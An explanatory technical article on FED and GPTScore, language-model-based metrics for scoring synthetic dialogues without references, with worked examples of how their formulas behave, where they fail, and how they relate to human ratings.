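# GPTScore and FED as Automatic Evaluators of Synthetic Dialogue: How They Score and Where They Fail

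## Scoring machine-written dialogues without a reference answer

The FED metric and GPTScore rate conversations automatically, using the probabilities that a language model assigns to text. Neither needs a reference answer or human ratings to train on. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) introduced FED (fine-grained evaluation of dialog), which scores a conversation by how likely a model is to respond to it with praise or a complaint. *GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more general method, which scores a text by its probability given an instruction that names the quality to be rated. Builders of synthetic dialogue datasets have since used both to report how coherent, diverse or consistent their data are.

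### Synthetic dialogues and the demand for a score

A synthetic dialogue is a conversation written wholly or partly by a language model, usually to train or test other models. In *DiaSynth*, Suresh, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that existing collections of human dialogue are either too general or too small for fields such as healthcare and academic discussion. Their system has a model split each topic into subtopics, invent speakers to suit each subtopic, and write conversations between them. It produced 1,035 to 1,410 dialogues per run from 16 topics, in two to four hours. In *TOOLFLOW*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) collected 8,000 dialogues by having copies of GPT-4 play a user, an assistant and the software tools that the assistant calls.

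Few teams can read that much text closely, so they rely on automatic checks, including to filter dialogues. Wang and colleagues used rules to discard incomplete dialogues and malformed tool calls. The pipeline in *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026) is stricter. It adds a dialogue to the training pool only if its dialogue-level score is 1.0 and its turn-level score is above 0.9.

Researchers also use scores to compare generators. Suresh and colleagues gave four models the same topics and scored their output with FED, GPTScore and G-Eval, in which a model rates text on a numerical scale. In *DialogueForge*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used automatic scores and found that larger models generally wrote better dialogues than smaller ones and that quality fell as conversations grew longer. Researchers can also compare versions of a single pipeline this way. When Wang and colleagues removed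 the step that plans a conversation, GPT-4's average rating for naturalness dropped from 3.72 to 3.00.

Finally, a team that publishes a dataset has to report its quality to users. Many teams now do this with a prompted judge, a language model told to write out or choose a rating. *ToolWeave* (2026), for example, reports ratings from 1 to 5 for naturalness, coherence, helpfulness and accuracy.

Human raters could do all of this, but Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) observe in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* that human evaluation is so slow and expensive that researchers usually save it for the final test of a system. Mehri and Eskenazi, for example, asked five people 38 questions about each of 124 conversations, for a total of 23,560 answers. Asking the same questions about 8,000 dialogues would require 1.52 million answers.

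### Why word overlap fails

The older way to score text automatically is to compare it with a reference, a human-written answer that counts as correct. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that the two texts share, and ROUGE does something similar for summaries. This is tolerable in translation, where the source sentence limits what a correct answer can look like, but a remark in conversation allows a much wider range of replies.

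*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with scoring replies against a reference. In its example, one speaker suggests going to the cinema. In the reference reply, the other speaker hates films and wants to do something active, while a model's reply welcomes the idea and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are reasonable, but the model's gets a BLEU score of zero because they share no words.

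The same researchers compared such scores with human ratings, using a correlation where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. On Twitter conversations, the best word-overlap score reached 0.36 and ROUGE only 0.12. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, none of the correlations differed reliably from zero. Two halves of the human panel agreed with each other at about 0.95 on both datasets, so inconsistent human ratings don't explain the low correlations. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports a worse result on ConvAI2, a dataset of small talk, where BLEU correlated with human ratings at -0.883 and ROUGE at -0.799, meaning that more overlap went with lower ratings.

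*Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) found that most metrics ranked human replies below model replies when given a single reference, and ranked human replies highest when given several references per conversation. But no team can write down every acceptable reply. Synthetic dialogues have a more basic problem, because there is usually no human original at all. A topic and two invented speakers could lead to any number of good conversations, and once two conversations diverge, their later lines respond to different remarks.

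Yeh and colleagues define a reference-free metric as a function of only the dialogue context and the response, so it does not compare the response with a human reference. To rate a whole conversation, the metric uses only the conversation as input.

### Token probability, log-likelihood and mean token loss

What FED and GPTScore put in place of the reference is a scoring model, the language model whose probabilities produce the score. It need not be the model that wrote the dialogue. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability given everything before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these. Suppose that a speaker proposes a picnic and the reply is "That sounds fun", and that the scoring model assigns its three tokens the following (invented) probabilities:

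| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| That | 0.5 | -0.693 |
| sounds | 0.2 | -1.609 |
| fun | 0.1 | -2.303 |
| Whole reply | 0.01 | -4.605 |

Products of many probabilities become too small to handle, so researchers add logarithms instead. The sum, -4.605 here, is the log-likelihood of the reply. It is never above zero, and a value nearer to zero means a more probable text. Dividing by the number of tokens and changing the sign gives the mean token loss, here 4.605 / 3 = 1.535. A higher loss means the text is less predictable to the model. Some papers report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the mean token loss. For this reply it is about 4.6, which corresponds to a choice among four or five equally likely tokens at every step.

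The two measures can rank replies differently. A reply of six tokens, each with probability 0.4, has a log-likelihood of -5.498, so it is less probable than "That sounds fun", but its mean token loss is only 0.916, so it is more predictable per token. Readers therefore need to know whether a published score is a sum or an average over tokens.

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena, a chatbot built at Google. Versions of Meena that predicted human conversations better, as measured by lower perplexity, also gave replies that people more often called sensible and specific, and the fit was close (R² = 0.93). This links prediction to the quality of what a model writes, but it does not follow that any text a model finds probable is good. Adiwardana and colleagues also tried a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't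 know" and every statement with "ok". Raters called 70% of its replies sensible and none of them specific, though such replies are surely among the easiest to predict. FED and GPTScore avoid the crudest form of this problem because they tie the probability to a named quality, FED through the wording of a follow-up remark and GPTScore through the wording of an instruction.

### The FED dataset

To find out whether such a score is any good, researchers need conversations that people have already rated. Mehri and Eskenazi published a set along with their metric, and the FED dataset, as it is known, has since served to test many other metrics, GPTScore among them. It has 124 conversations: 40 between a human and Meena, 44 between a human and Mitsuku, an older chatbot with many hand-built parts, and 40 between two humans, one of whom played the part of the system. (*FineD-Eval* (2022), a later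 paper on dialogue metrics, counts 125, with one more human pair.)

The conversations in the FED dataset all come from a collection that Adiwardana and colleagues released. Conversations in that collection open with "Hi!" and have no set topic. Those in the FED dataset are short, averaging 12.72 utterances according to *FineD-Eval*.

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated each conversation. They did not know which system they were reading, because every mention of its name had become "System". Each worker first saw three of the system's responses in turn and rated them at the turn level, that is, one response at a time, on eight criteria:

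- interesting, engaging, specific and relevant
- correct, semantically appropriate, understandable and fluent

The worker then read the entire conversation and rated the system at the dialogue level on ten more:

- coherent, able to recover from errors, consistent, diverse and deep in its treatment of topics
- likeable, understanding, flexible, informative and inquisitive

At both levels, annotators also rated their overall impression on a five-point scale. For most criteria they could answer "No", "Somewhat", "Yes" or "N/A", and they had to justify any "N/A" in writing.

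Two conversations reproduced in *FineD-Eval* show how widely raters' scores vary. In the one with the highest overall rating, a bot discusses why a user's croissants are not flaky enough and suggests that the oven temperature may be the cause. Raters gave it 3.0 out of 3 for coherence and 5.0 out of 5 overall. In another, ranked 119th, a bot defines friendship as "Being friends", declines to explain, and later calls the user a Luddite. Raters gave it 1.5 for coherence and 1.5 overall.

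Mehri and Eskenazi cleaned the ratings by removing, for each question, the label furthest from the mean of the five labels if it was more than half a standard deviation away. This rule removes a label whenever the workers disagree at all, even if there is no outlier, because the furthest of five labels that are not all the same is always at least 0.89 standard deviations from the mean.

### Coherence, diversity and consistency

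The table covers the three dialogue-level criteria, out of ten, that matter most for synthetic data. It gives each question as the workers saw it, the agreement among workers, and the average ratings. Agreement is the correlation between individual workers' answers and the average answer to the same question.

| Criterion | Question | Agreement | Mitsuku | Meena | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
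| Coherence (1-3) | "Throughout the dialog, is the system coherent and maintain a good conversation flow?" | 0.809 | 2.20 | 2.88 | 2.94 |
| Diversity (1-3) | "Is there diversity in the system responses?" | 0.789 | 2.23 | 2.46 | 2.88 |
| Consistency (0-1) | "Is the system consistent in the information it provides throughout the conversation?" | 0.562 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Consistency was a yes/no question. Mehri and Eskenazi left out "Somewhat" because, in their view, a dialogue either contains an inconsistency or does not, and they suspect that this lowered the agreement. Another possible reason is that, as the averages show, nearly all the answers were yes, even for the weakest chatbot. When ratings vary so little, a few stray answers can change the ordering. The cleaning rule is also a problem here, because if one worker in five notices a contradiction that the others missed, the rule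 discards that worker's "no".

Coherence is whether each response fits what came before it in the conversation. In GPTScore, Fu and colleagues define it more loosely, as how much the text makes sense. Their wording for diversity is identical to FED's, and their wording for consistency is nearly identical.

In FED, diversity means variety within one speaker's responses in one conversation. Makers of datasets often use the word for variety across the whole collection. Wang and colleagues measure that by counting words over all their dialogues. The share of three-word sequences that are distinct, for example, rose from 0.31 to 0.49 with their full method. Suresh and colleagues also report a dataset-wide figure called diversity, next to FED's. A dataset can easily have the first kind of variety without the second. A thousand copies of one lively conversation could each earn full marks on FED's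 question, but the dataset would still be worthless for most purposes.

Consistency means that a speaker does not contradict what he or she has said. A dialogue can be fluent and coherent and still fail on this. For example, a speaker might mention being a vegetarian in the second turn and, ten turns later, answer a question about restaurants by recommending the steak she had on Friday. The answer is grammatical, relevant and specific, so only someone who remembers the earlier turn would notice the fault. Studies of simulated speakers often test for more than this. The rubric in *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) checks the simulated user's turns against a written profile, including tone and expertise, whereas FED's raters had no profile to check against. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has separate measures for inconsistency within an utterance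 and across the dialogue.

For every criterion, FED's questions are about "the system", one speaker whose partner is human. In many synthetic dialogues, however, a model writes both sides, so whoever applies the questions has to decide whose responses they refer to.

### Correlation with human ratings, and what it leaves out

The usual test of a metric is its human correlation, the Spearman rank correlation between automatic scores and human ratings. To compute it, one ranks the dialogues by automatic score, ranks them again by human rating, and compares the ranks. With *n* dialogues and no ties, the formula is

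ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a dialogue's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are identical and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. If five dialogues are in the same order except that the top two have changed places, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 0.9.

A metric's correlation with human ratings can depend on who the raters are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one prompted judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two panels. The scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers, although each panel's average ratings were reliable. A correlation on the FED dataset likewise measures agreement with the Mechanical Turk workers who rated it, and other readers might rank the same conversations differently.

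Because the formula uses only ranks, it ignores how high the scores or the ratings are. Here is an invented metric applied to two sets of five dialogues, with human ratings out of 5:

| Automatic score | Human rating, set A | Human rating, set B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.94 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.92 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.90 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

The correlation is 1 in both sets, yet a dialogue that scores 0.97 is excellent in set A and poor in set B, and the score alone doesn't show which. The scores haven't been calibrated, meaning fitted to or checked against human ratings so that a given score corresponds to a known rating or a known rate of error.

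Recent work on prompted judges shows that ranking texts as people do is separate from giving scores close to theirs. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) reports that 14 of 17 calibration methods brought judges' scores significantly closer to human ratings, but the median rank correlation was 0.494 both before and after calibration. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two judges had similar rank correlations with human ratings, 0.258 and 0.303, but one overrated the texts by 23 points on average and the other by fewer than 10.

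How much this matters depends on the use. A team choosing the better of two generators can rely on a good ranking if it doesn't read much into the size of the difference. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) describes a judge that ordered programs much as a human rater did (0.77) but reported a gap 2.8 times as large. A team filtering dialogues with a threshold, such as the 0.9 in *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue*, can rely on it to keep bad ones out only if someone has checked what people think of the dialogues that score just above it.

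## How FED turns imagined replies into a score

People often show what they think of a remark by how they reply, as when someone answers a story with "That's not very interesting." In 2019, Eskenazi and others proposed judging a dialogue system's remarks by the user's next response, and FED builds on that idea. Real users seldom comment so plainly, however, and Mehri and Eskenazi point out that even if they did so regularly, their comments would be hard to interpret without training data. FED therefore uses a language model in place of the user. FED supplies a fixed reply, called a follow-up utterance, rather than having the model write one, and computes the probability the model assigns to it at that point in the conversation.

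The procedure for one criterion has four steps:

1. Take the text of the dialogue and append a follow-up utterance, such as "Stop repeating yourself!"
2. Compute a log-likelihood with the scoring model.
3. Do the same for every other follow-up utterance that belongs to the criterion. Some are praise (positive) and some are complaints (negative).
4. Add up the results for the praise and subtract the total for the complaints.

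### DialoGPT as the scoring model

FED's scoring model is Microsoft's DialoGPT, a version of the early language model GPT-2 trained on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from Reddit. Mehri and Eskenazi reason that because DialoGPT's replies depend on the preceding conversation, its probabilities must reflect something of what makes people reply with interest or irritation. Other researchers had used a similar approach with BERT, another language model, to solve common-sense puzzles by checking which answer made the more probable sentence. For dialogue quality, the idea was only a hypothesis. There was no training data to test it directly, so the evidence for it is how well FED's scores match human ratings.

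Mehri and Eskenazi tried four versions of DialoGPT: two sizes, with 345 million and 762 million parameters, each either trained from scratch or developed from GPT-2. They left out the smallest size, with 117 million, because DialoGPT's developers had found that it performed poorly. The example in Shikib Mehri's code repository, *FED*, loads the largest size, which is still tiny by current standards. AlphaNeural's *A State-of-the-Art Large-scale Pretrained Response Generation Model (DialoGPT)*, a copy of the project's page, carries a notice that the project has ended and recommends its successor, GODEL, to anyone who isn't trying to reproduce earlier results.

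The training data also limit what DialoGPT can learn to detect. Reddit comments vary a lot in how interesting they are, but nearly all are understandable, so the model has seen few replies to incomprehensible ones. Reddit threads also have many participants, and a reply is unlikely to point out that someone has contradicted an earlier comment. Mehri and Eskenazi therefore find it unsurprising that FED struggles with consistency. They leave open whether it works for conversations with a practical goal, which DialoGPT had not seen in training. Many synthetic dialogues have such a goal, including the tool-using conversations that Wang and colleagues generated.

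### The formula and the follow-up utterances

In the paper, the score for a criterion is

score = Σ *D*(*c* + *r*, *p*ᵢ) − Σ *D*(*c* + *r*, *n*ᵢ),

where *c* is the conversation so far, *r* is the response being rated, the *p*ᵢ are the positive follow-ups and the *n*ᵢ are the negative ones. *D* is the log-likelihood of DialoGPT producing the follow-up after that text. To rate a whole conversation, one drops *r*. Suppose a criterion had one follow-up of each kind, and that the praise had a log-likelihood of -9 and the complaint -12. The score would be 3, which means that the praise was about 20 times as probable as the complaint (*e*³ ≈ 20).

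Mehri and Eskenazi gave DialoGPT the entire conversation for relevance, correctness and all ten dialogue-level criteria, but only the response itself for the other turn-level criteria. FED's overall score at each level is the average of the scores for that level's criteria.

*Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood* (De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues, 2022) lists 63 different follow-up utterances that FED uses. The table gives those for coherence, diversity and consistency, and for two other dialogue-level criteria for contrast.

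| Criterion | Complaints | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | "You're making no sense at all." / "You're changing the topic so much!" / "You are so confusing." | None |
| Diversity | "Stop saying the same thing repeatedly." / "Why are you repeating yourself?" / "Stop repeating yourself!" | None |
| Consistency | "That's not what you said earlier!" / "Stop contradicting yourself!" | None |
| Likeability | "I don't like you." / "You're not very nice." / "You're not very fun to talk to." | "I like you!" / "You're super polite and fun to talk to" / "Great talking to you." |
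| Informativeness | "You're really boring." / "You don't really know much." | "You know a lot of facts!" / "Wow that's a lot of information." / "Thanks for all the information!" |

Eight of the 18 criteria have no praise among their imagined replies. These are coherence, error recovery, consistency, diversity, depth and understanding at the dialogue level, and relevance and correctness at the turn level. Mehri and Eskenazi left praise out on purpose. A person who gets an irrelevant answer may well say so, but hardly anyone praises a partner for staying relevant or consistent, so the probability of such a remark would be mostly noise.

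Mehri and Eskenazi wrote the follow-ups by hand and adjusted them slightly on 10 conversations, using the 762-million-parameter model developed from GPT-2. Those conversations came from the FED dataset, which they also used to test the metric, and they do not mention excluding the 10 from the test. The effect on the results is probably small, since the dataset has 124 conversations. De Bruyn and colleagues object that Mehri and Eskenazi do not justify their choice of follow-ups.

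Several criteria also have nearly the same follow-ups. For example, "You are so confusing" counts against coherence, and "You're really confusing" counts against error recovery. In *A Follow-up Study on Evaluation Metrics Using Follow-up Utterances*, Kawamoto, Okano and colleagues point out that three turn-level criteria (semantic appropriateness, understandability and fluency) have the same positive follow-ups. They doubt that FED measures all 18 criteria independently.

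Input format matters when FED scores synthetic dialogue. The example in Mehri's repository is small talk, passed to the program as one string with a marker between turns and no speaker names. It ends with one speaker asking which book the other has been reading. The natural reply is a title, so praise and complaints are both improbable, and only comparing them could be informative. The follow-up comes from whoever would speak next, and its "you" refers to whoever spoke last. If a synthetic dialogue ends with the user thanking the assistant, then "You're really boring" is a complaint about the user. To score the assistant, a team has to end the dialogue with the assistant's turn.

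### What the log-likelihood covers

The formula appears to define *D* as the log-likelihood of the follow-up alone, given the dialogue. De Bruyn et al. and Kawamoto et al. both report that FED instead computes it over the dialogue and the follow-up together. The dialogue is usually much longer than the follow-up, so most of the value comes from how predictable the dialogue is.

FED's score also depends on whether the log-likelihood is summed or averaged over tokens. De Bruyn and colleagues object that FED's scoring favours longer conversations, which would be true of a sum. When a criterion has only complaints as imagined replies, FED subtracts their log-likelihoods. Every extra token of dialogue makes a summed log-likelihood more negative, so subtracting it raises the score.

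However, the scores that Kawamoto and colleagues published are too small to be sums over tokens. They applied FED to 30-utterance conversations from a Japanese competition, and the teams' average scores ranged from 1.09 to 1.55. Even if each utterance had only five tokens and each token had a loss of only 1, the dialogue alone would add 150 to each criterion that has no praise. Scores this small imply an average over tokens, which is also what standard language-model software returns by default. If so, each follow-up yields a mean token loss for the dialogue and follow-up together, and the score is the loss with complaints minus the loss with praise. This is the paper's subtraction with both signs reversed, because a loss is a negative log-likelihood.

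The mean is easy to write down. If the dialogue has *T* tokens with a mean loss of *a*, and the follow-up has *k* tokens with a mean loss of *b*, then the mean token loss of the combined text is

(*Ta* + *kb*) / (*T* + *k*).

Here is an invented example with a dialogue of 190 tokens and follow-ups of 10 tokens, in which the praise is slightly more predictable than the complaint:

| Follow-up | Loss from the dialogue | Loss from the follow-up | Total | Mean over 200 tokens |
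|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 190 × 0.95 = 180.5 | 10 × 3.0 = 30 | 210.5 | 1.0525 |
| Praise | 190 × 0.95 = 180.5 | 10 × 2.8 = 28 | 208.5 | 1.0425 |

If the criterion has only complaints, the score is about 1.05 because there is nothing to subtract. If it has both complaints and positive replies, the score is 1.0525 − 1.0425 = 0.01.

### Criteria with only complaints

The score of 1.05 barely reflects how likely the complaint is, because the dialogue contributes 180.5 of the 210.5, or 86%. Raising the dialogue's mean loss by 0.1 adds 0.095 to the score, while the same rise in the complaint's mean loss adds only 0.005. For coherence, diversity and consistency, FED therefore mostly measures how unpredictable the conversation is to DialoGPT, and less predictable text scores higher.

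This can reverse the ranking of two dialogues. In the next example, also invented, one dialogue is coherent and the other jumps between topics. The jumps make the second dialogue harder to predict and the reply "You're making no sense at all." more likely. Each dialogue has 190 tokens, and the complaint has 10.

| Dialogue | Mean loss of the dialogue | Mean loss of the complaint | Score from the complaint alone | Score from both together |
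|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 0.95 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.05 |
| Incoherent | 1.20 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.24 |

The complaint is about 22,000 times (*e*¹⁰) as probable after the incoherent dialogue, which is the kind of signal FED is supposed to detect. The coherent dialogue scores higher on the complaint alone but lower on the combined text, because the extra unpredictability of the dialogue's 190 tokens outweighs the change in the complaint's 10.

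The same flaw does less harm to diversity scores. A speaker who keeps repeating a sentence is easy to predict, so the dialogue's mean loss falls and its diversity score correctly falls too. The score would be lower even if the meaning of "Stop repeating yourself!" had no effect on DialoGPT's predictions. This may partly explain why FED agrees better with human ratings on diversity than on coherence or consistency.

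The consistency score has a separate problem, because a contradiction may involve only a word or two. When the vegetarian later recommends a steak, the earlier turn may make "steak" less expected. If that adds 5 to the total loss, the contradiction raises the consistency score by 5/200, or 0.025. "Stop contradicting yourself!" would have to become about 150 times as probable as before (*e*⁵ ≈ 148) to cancel that increase. If DialoGPT doesn't connect the two turns, neither probability changes and FED misses the contradiction.

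The scores for these criteria also tend to rise and fall together, because the same dialogue makes up most of the text scored for each. Suppose that in the first example the complaints about consistency had a mean loss of 3.6 instead of 3.0. The dialogue would score 1.08 for consistency and 1.05 for coherence. If the dialogue were less predictable, with a mean loss of 1.3, both scores would rise, to about 1.42 and 1.39. A reader might take the two improvements for separate findings, although both come from the same change in predictability.

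### Criteria with praise and complaints

When a criterion has both kinds of follow-up, the dialogue's own loss nearly cancels. With follow-ups of equal length it cancels exactly, and what is left is

*k*(*b*ₙ − *b*ₚ) / (*T* + *k*),

where *b*ₙ is the mean loss of the complaint and *b*ₚ that of the praise. This does measure what FED is supposed to measure, but on a very compressed scale. In the first example the praise is about seven times as probable as the complaint (*e*² ≈ 7.4), and the score is only 0.01. In a dialogue of 990 tokens, the same preference for praise would give 0.002, which rounds to zero in a table with two decimal places. Datasets with longer conversations will therefore tend to score closer to zero on these criteria, even if the replies that DialoGPT expects are equally favourable.

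Subtraction leaves a remainder when the follow-ups differ in length. Suppose the praise has only 5 tokens, the complaint still has 10, and every token of both has a loss of 3.0. The combined text has a mean loss of 1.053 with the complaint and 1.003 with the praise, so the score is 0.05. That is five times the score in the first example, although the two remarks are equally predictable per token under DialoGPT. The remainder also depends on the dialogue. If the dialogue's mean loss were 1.5 instead of 0.95, the score would be 0.037. Predictability therefore still has some influence on these criteria, but in the opposite direction, with more predictable dialogues scoring higher.

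The number of follow-ups can also matter. The paper's formula adds up their scores, but Kawamoto and colleagues describe FED as subtracting the mean for the complaints from the mean for the praise. For coherence, the ranking is the same either way, since the total over three complaints is three times their mean. Informativeness has three remarks of praise and two complaints, so with totals, one copy of the dialogue's loss would not cancel. Using the losses from the first example, the score would be 2 × 1.0525 − 3 × 1.0425 = −1.02 with totals, compared with 0.01 with means.

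### Why FED scores can exceed 1

For a criterion with only complaints, the FED score is a mean token loss, which can be any number from zero up. Readers may mistake an automatic consistency score of 0.95 for 95% consistency, or assume it is on the same scale as the human consistency ratings, which run from 0 to 1. A score of 1.05 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.9. If DialoGPT spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss would be 10.8, so a string of random words could get an excellent score for coherence.

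Published FED scores go well above 1. Kawamoto and colleagues also ran FED on English conversations from ConvAI2, and the average scores of the seven competing teams ranged from 2.97 to 3.71.

Scores can be negative too. Kawamoto and colleagues tried a version of FED that scores only the follow-up and uses some of the 18 criteria. On ConvAI2, every selected criterion had both praise and complaints, and the teams' averages ran from -0.86 to -0.46. Even the best team's conversations made complaints more likely than praise by this measure, so zero is not a neutral point between good and bad. On two sets of Japanese conversations, the selection included criteria with no praise, and the averages ran from 7.03 to 9.86. The language and the scoring model also differed, but a jump like this is expected when there is no praise to subtract.

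### FULL, a version that scores only the follow-up

De Bruyn and colleagues designed a variant, FULL (Follow-Up Log-Likelihood), that leaves out the dialogue's probability. The scoring model still takes the whole conversation as input, but only the follow-up's tokens count towards the score. They reason that the score should estimate how likely the follow-up is, and that including the conversation's probability rewards or penalises the conversation for how closely it resembles the scoring model's training data. Of the two dialogues above, FULL's approach would rank the coherent one higher.

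They also replaced DialoGPT with Blender, a chatbot model. They compared several sizes of DialoGPT, GPT-2 and Blender by how closely the probabilities of the follow-ups tracked human ratings of overall quality in the FED dataset. A large version of Blender did best. The version with 3 billion parameters differed only slightly from the one with 400 million, so they chose the smaller.

To choose the follow-ups, they tested all 63 of FED's on the same dataset, combined the rankings for single responses and whole conversations, removed near-duplicates and kept the top five. All five are complaints, and they come from five different FED criteria:

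- "Not really relevant here." (specificity)
- "You're really confusing." (error recovery)
- "You're really boring." (informativeness)
- "What are you trying to say?" (understanding)
- "You don't seem interested." (inquisitiveness)

Complaints had an average correlation of 0.39 with human ratings, compared with 0.24 for praise, which supports Mehri and Eskenazi's view that complaints are more informative. "Wow! That's really cool!" was among the least useful remarks, perhaps because people say it about almost anything.

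De Bruyn and colleagues admit that FULL's choice of five follow-ups is arbitrary, but a short list saves computation because the model has to process the text again for each follow-up. According to Kawamoto and colleagues, FED averages 4.05 follow-ups per criterion, or about 73 in all. Scoring 8,000 dialogues therefore takes about 584,000 passes through the model with FED, compared with 40,000 with FULL.

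FULL also has drawbacks. De Bruyn and colleagues used human ratings to choose both the model and the remarks, then reported FULL's performance on the same conversations. They describe the method as unsupervised "except in the choice of follow-ups", but the follow-ups are most of the method. Kawamoto and colleagues suspect that the five remarks are adapted to the FED dataset.

FULL also gives a single score for overall quality. De Bruyn and colleagues dropped separate criteria because the follow-ups for one criterion often correlated better with human ratings of another. For instance, follow-ups meant to measure how engaging a response was could better predict whether it was correct. None of FULL's five follow-ups is about repetition or contradiction, so it cannot replace FED for a team that wants to report diversity or consistency.

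In practice, a higher FULL score means a better conversation, although the printed formula implies the opposite. The formula adds up the log-likelihoods of five complaints, so a worse conversation would get a higher score. But De Bruyn and colleagues associate a likely complaint with a "low log-likelihood", which makes sense only if they mean the loss, and the FULL scores in Kawamoto and colleagues are all positive, as losses are.

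De Bruyn and colleagues warn that the score is meaningful only for comparing systems. Those systems must also be scored with the same model. Kawamoto and colleagues obtained FULL scores of 8.11 to 8.44 for the English teams with Blender, and 3.38 to 3.94 for the Japanese teams with a Japanese model. The gap does not show that the English conversations were better, because the two models assign probabilities differently.

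## How GPTScore turns token probabilities into a score

To add a criterion to GPTScore, the user writes an instruction, whereas FED needs someone to think of remarks that a pleased or annoyed listener might make. Fu and colleagues reason that a model instructed to write a fluent summary will assign a higher probability to a fluent summary than to a clumsy one. In principle, this works for any quality a person can describe. They tested the method on 22 criteria in four tasks: summarising, translating, describing data in sentences, and replying in conversation.

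The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Describe the task and define the criterion.
2. Put both into a template, along with the context, such as the article that a summary is based on.
3. Add the text to be evaluated, and have the scoring model compute the log-probability of each of its tokens.
4. Multiply each log-probability by a weight and add up the results.

As a formula, this is

GPTScore(*h* | *d*, *a*, *S*) = Σ *w*ₜ log *p*(*h*ₜ | *h*₁, …, *h*ₜ₋₁, *T*(*d*, *a*, *S*), *θ*),

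where *h* is the text under evaluation and *h*ₜ its token at position *t*. The task description is *d*, the criterion (or "aspect") is *a*, the context is *S*, and *T* is the template that combines them. *θ* stands for the scoring model's parameters, and *w*ₜ is the weight of the token.

To score a summary's fluency, Fu and colleagues start from the definition "Is the generated text well-written and grammatical?" and turn it into an instruction to generate a fluent and grammatical summary of the following text. The article, the label "Tl;dr" and the summary follow the instruction. Only the summary's tokens count towards the score. The instruction and the article affect the score only by changing the probabilities of those tokens.

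The "Tl;dr" layout comes from OpenAI's published GPT-3 examples. Fu and colleagues left a fuller study of other wordings to future work, so it is unclear how much their results depend on these prompts.

The context can also be a human-written reference. To evaluate translations, Fu and colleagues prompt the model to rewrite a reference translation, then score the candidate as if it were the rewrite. GPTScore is not reference-free when used this way. For dialogue, they use only the conversation as context.

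### Sum or average

Fu and colleagues "treat each token equally", which could mean either of two weightings. If every weight is 1, the score is the log-likelihood of the text. If every weight is 1 divided by the number of tokens, the score is the average log-probability, which is the mean token loss with its sign reversed. Fu and colleagues don't specify which they use in the paper's description of the method or in the instructions in their code repository.

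The choice can change which text wins. Suppose that the context is the question "How was the concert?" and that a scoring model assigns these invented log-probabilities to three replies:

| Reply | Tokens | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fine." | 2 | -2.0 | -1.0 |
| "Loud, but the last song was lovely." | 9 | -5.4 | -0.6 |
| "Fine, thank you very much for asking." | 9 | -3.6 | -0.4 |

"Fine." has a higher sum than the reply about the last song because every extra token lowers the sum. Dividing by length removes that penalty, and the reply about the last song then scores higher. But averaging also rewards padding. The third reply adds only politeness to the first, yet it has the best average because the words in a stock phrase are easy to predict once the phrase has begun.

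Summing token log-probabilities penalizes long dialogues heavily. At an average of -0.95 per token, a 200-token dialogue sums to -190 and a 400-token dialogue to -380, so a dataset with longer dialogues would score much lower.

A similar choice arises when a team averages over a dataset. UK AISI's *Perplexity*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software Inspect, describes two averages. One gives every token equal weight, so long texts count for more, and the other gives every text equal weight. If one dialogue has 100 tokens with a mean token loss of 2.0 and another has 900 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0, weighting by token gives an average loss of 1.1 (a perplexity of about 3.0), while weighting by dialogue gives 1.5 (a perplexity of about 4.5).

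### Three settings and 19 scoring models

Fu and colleagues tested GPTScore with no instruction, with an instruction, and with an instruction plus a few examples. The examples come before the text being evaluated and use the same layout. They are texts that people have judged to be good, so using them requires some human judgement but no training.

Without an instruction, the prompt doesn't name a criterion, so a summary gets the same score for fluency as for coherence if the context is the same. Comparing the first two settings shows how much naming the criterion adds. The table gives the average correlation with human ratings over all 19 scoring models on SummEval, a set of human-rated news summaries. Fu and colleagues multiply correlations by 100, so 40.4 means 0.404.

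| Criterion | No instruction | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 40.4 | 41.4 |
| Fluency | 35.8 | 37.2 |
| Relevance | 31.3 | 32.2 |
| Coherence | 38.0 | 40.2 |

The instruction helps, but nearly all of the agreement with human ratings is there without it. On Newsroom, another collection of news summaries, it raised the average by 0.5 at most. Some individual results improved much more. On a third dataset, using the GPT-3 model text-curie-001, the correlation for how much of the reference's content a summary covers rose from 36.1 to 45.1. Still, the scores mostly reflect how probable the summary is given its article, and the named criterion adjusts them only slightly, so separate scores for different criteria may be nearly the same.

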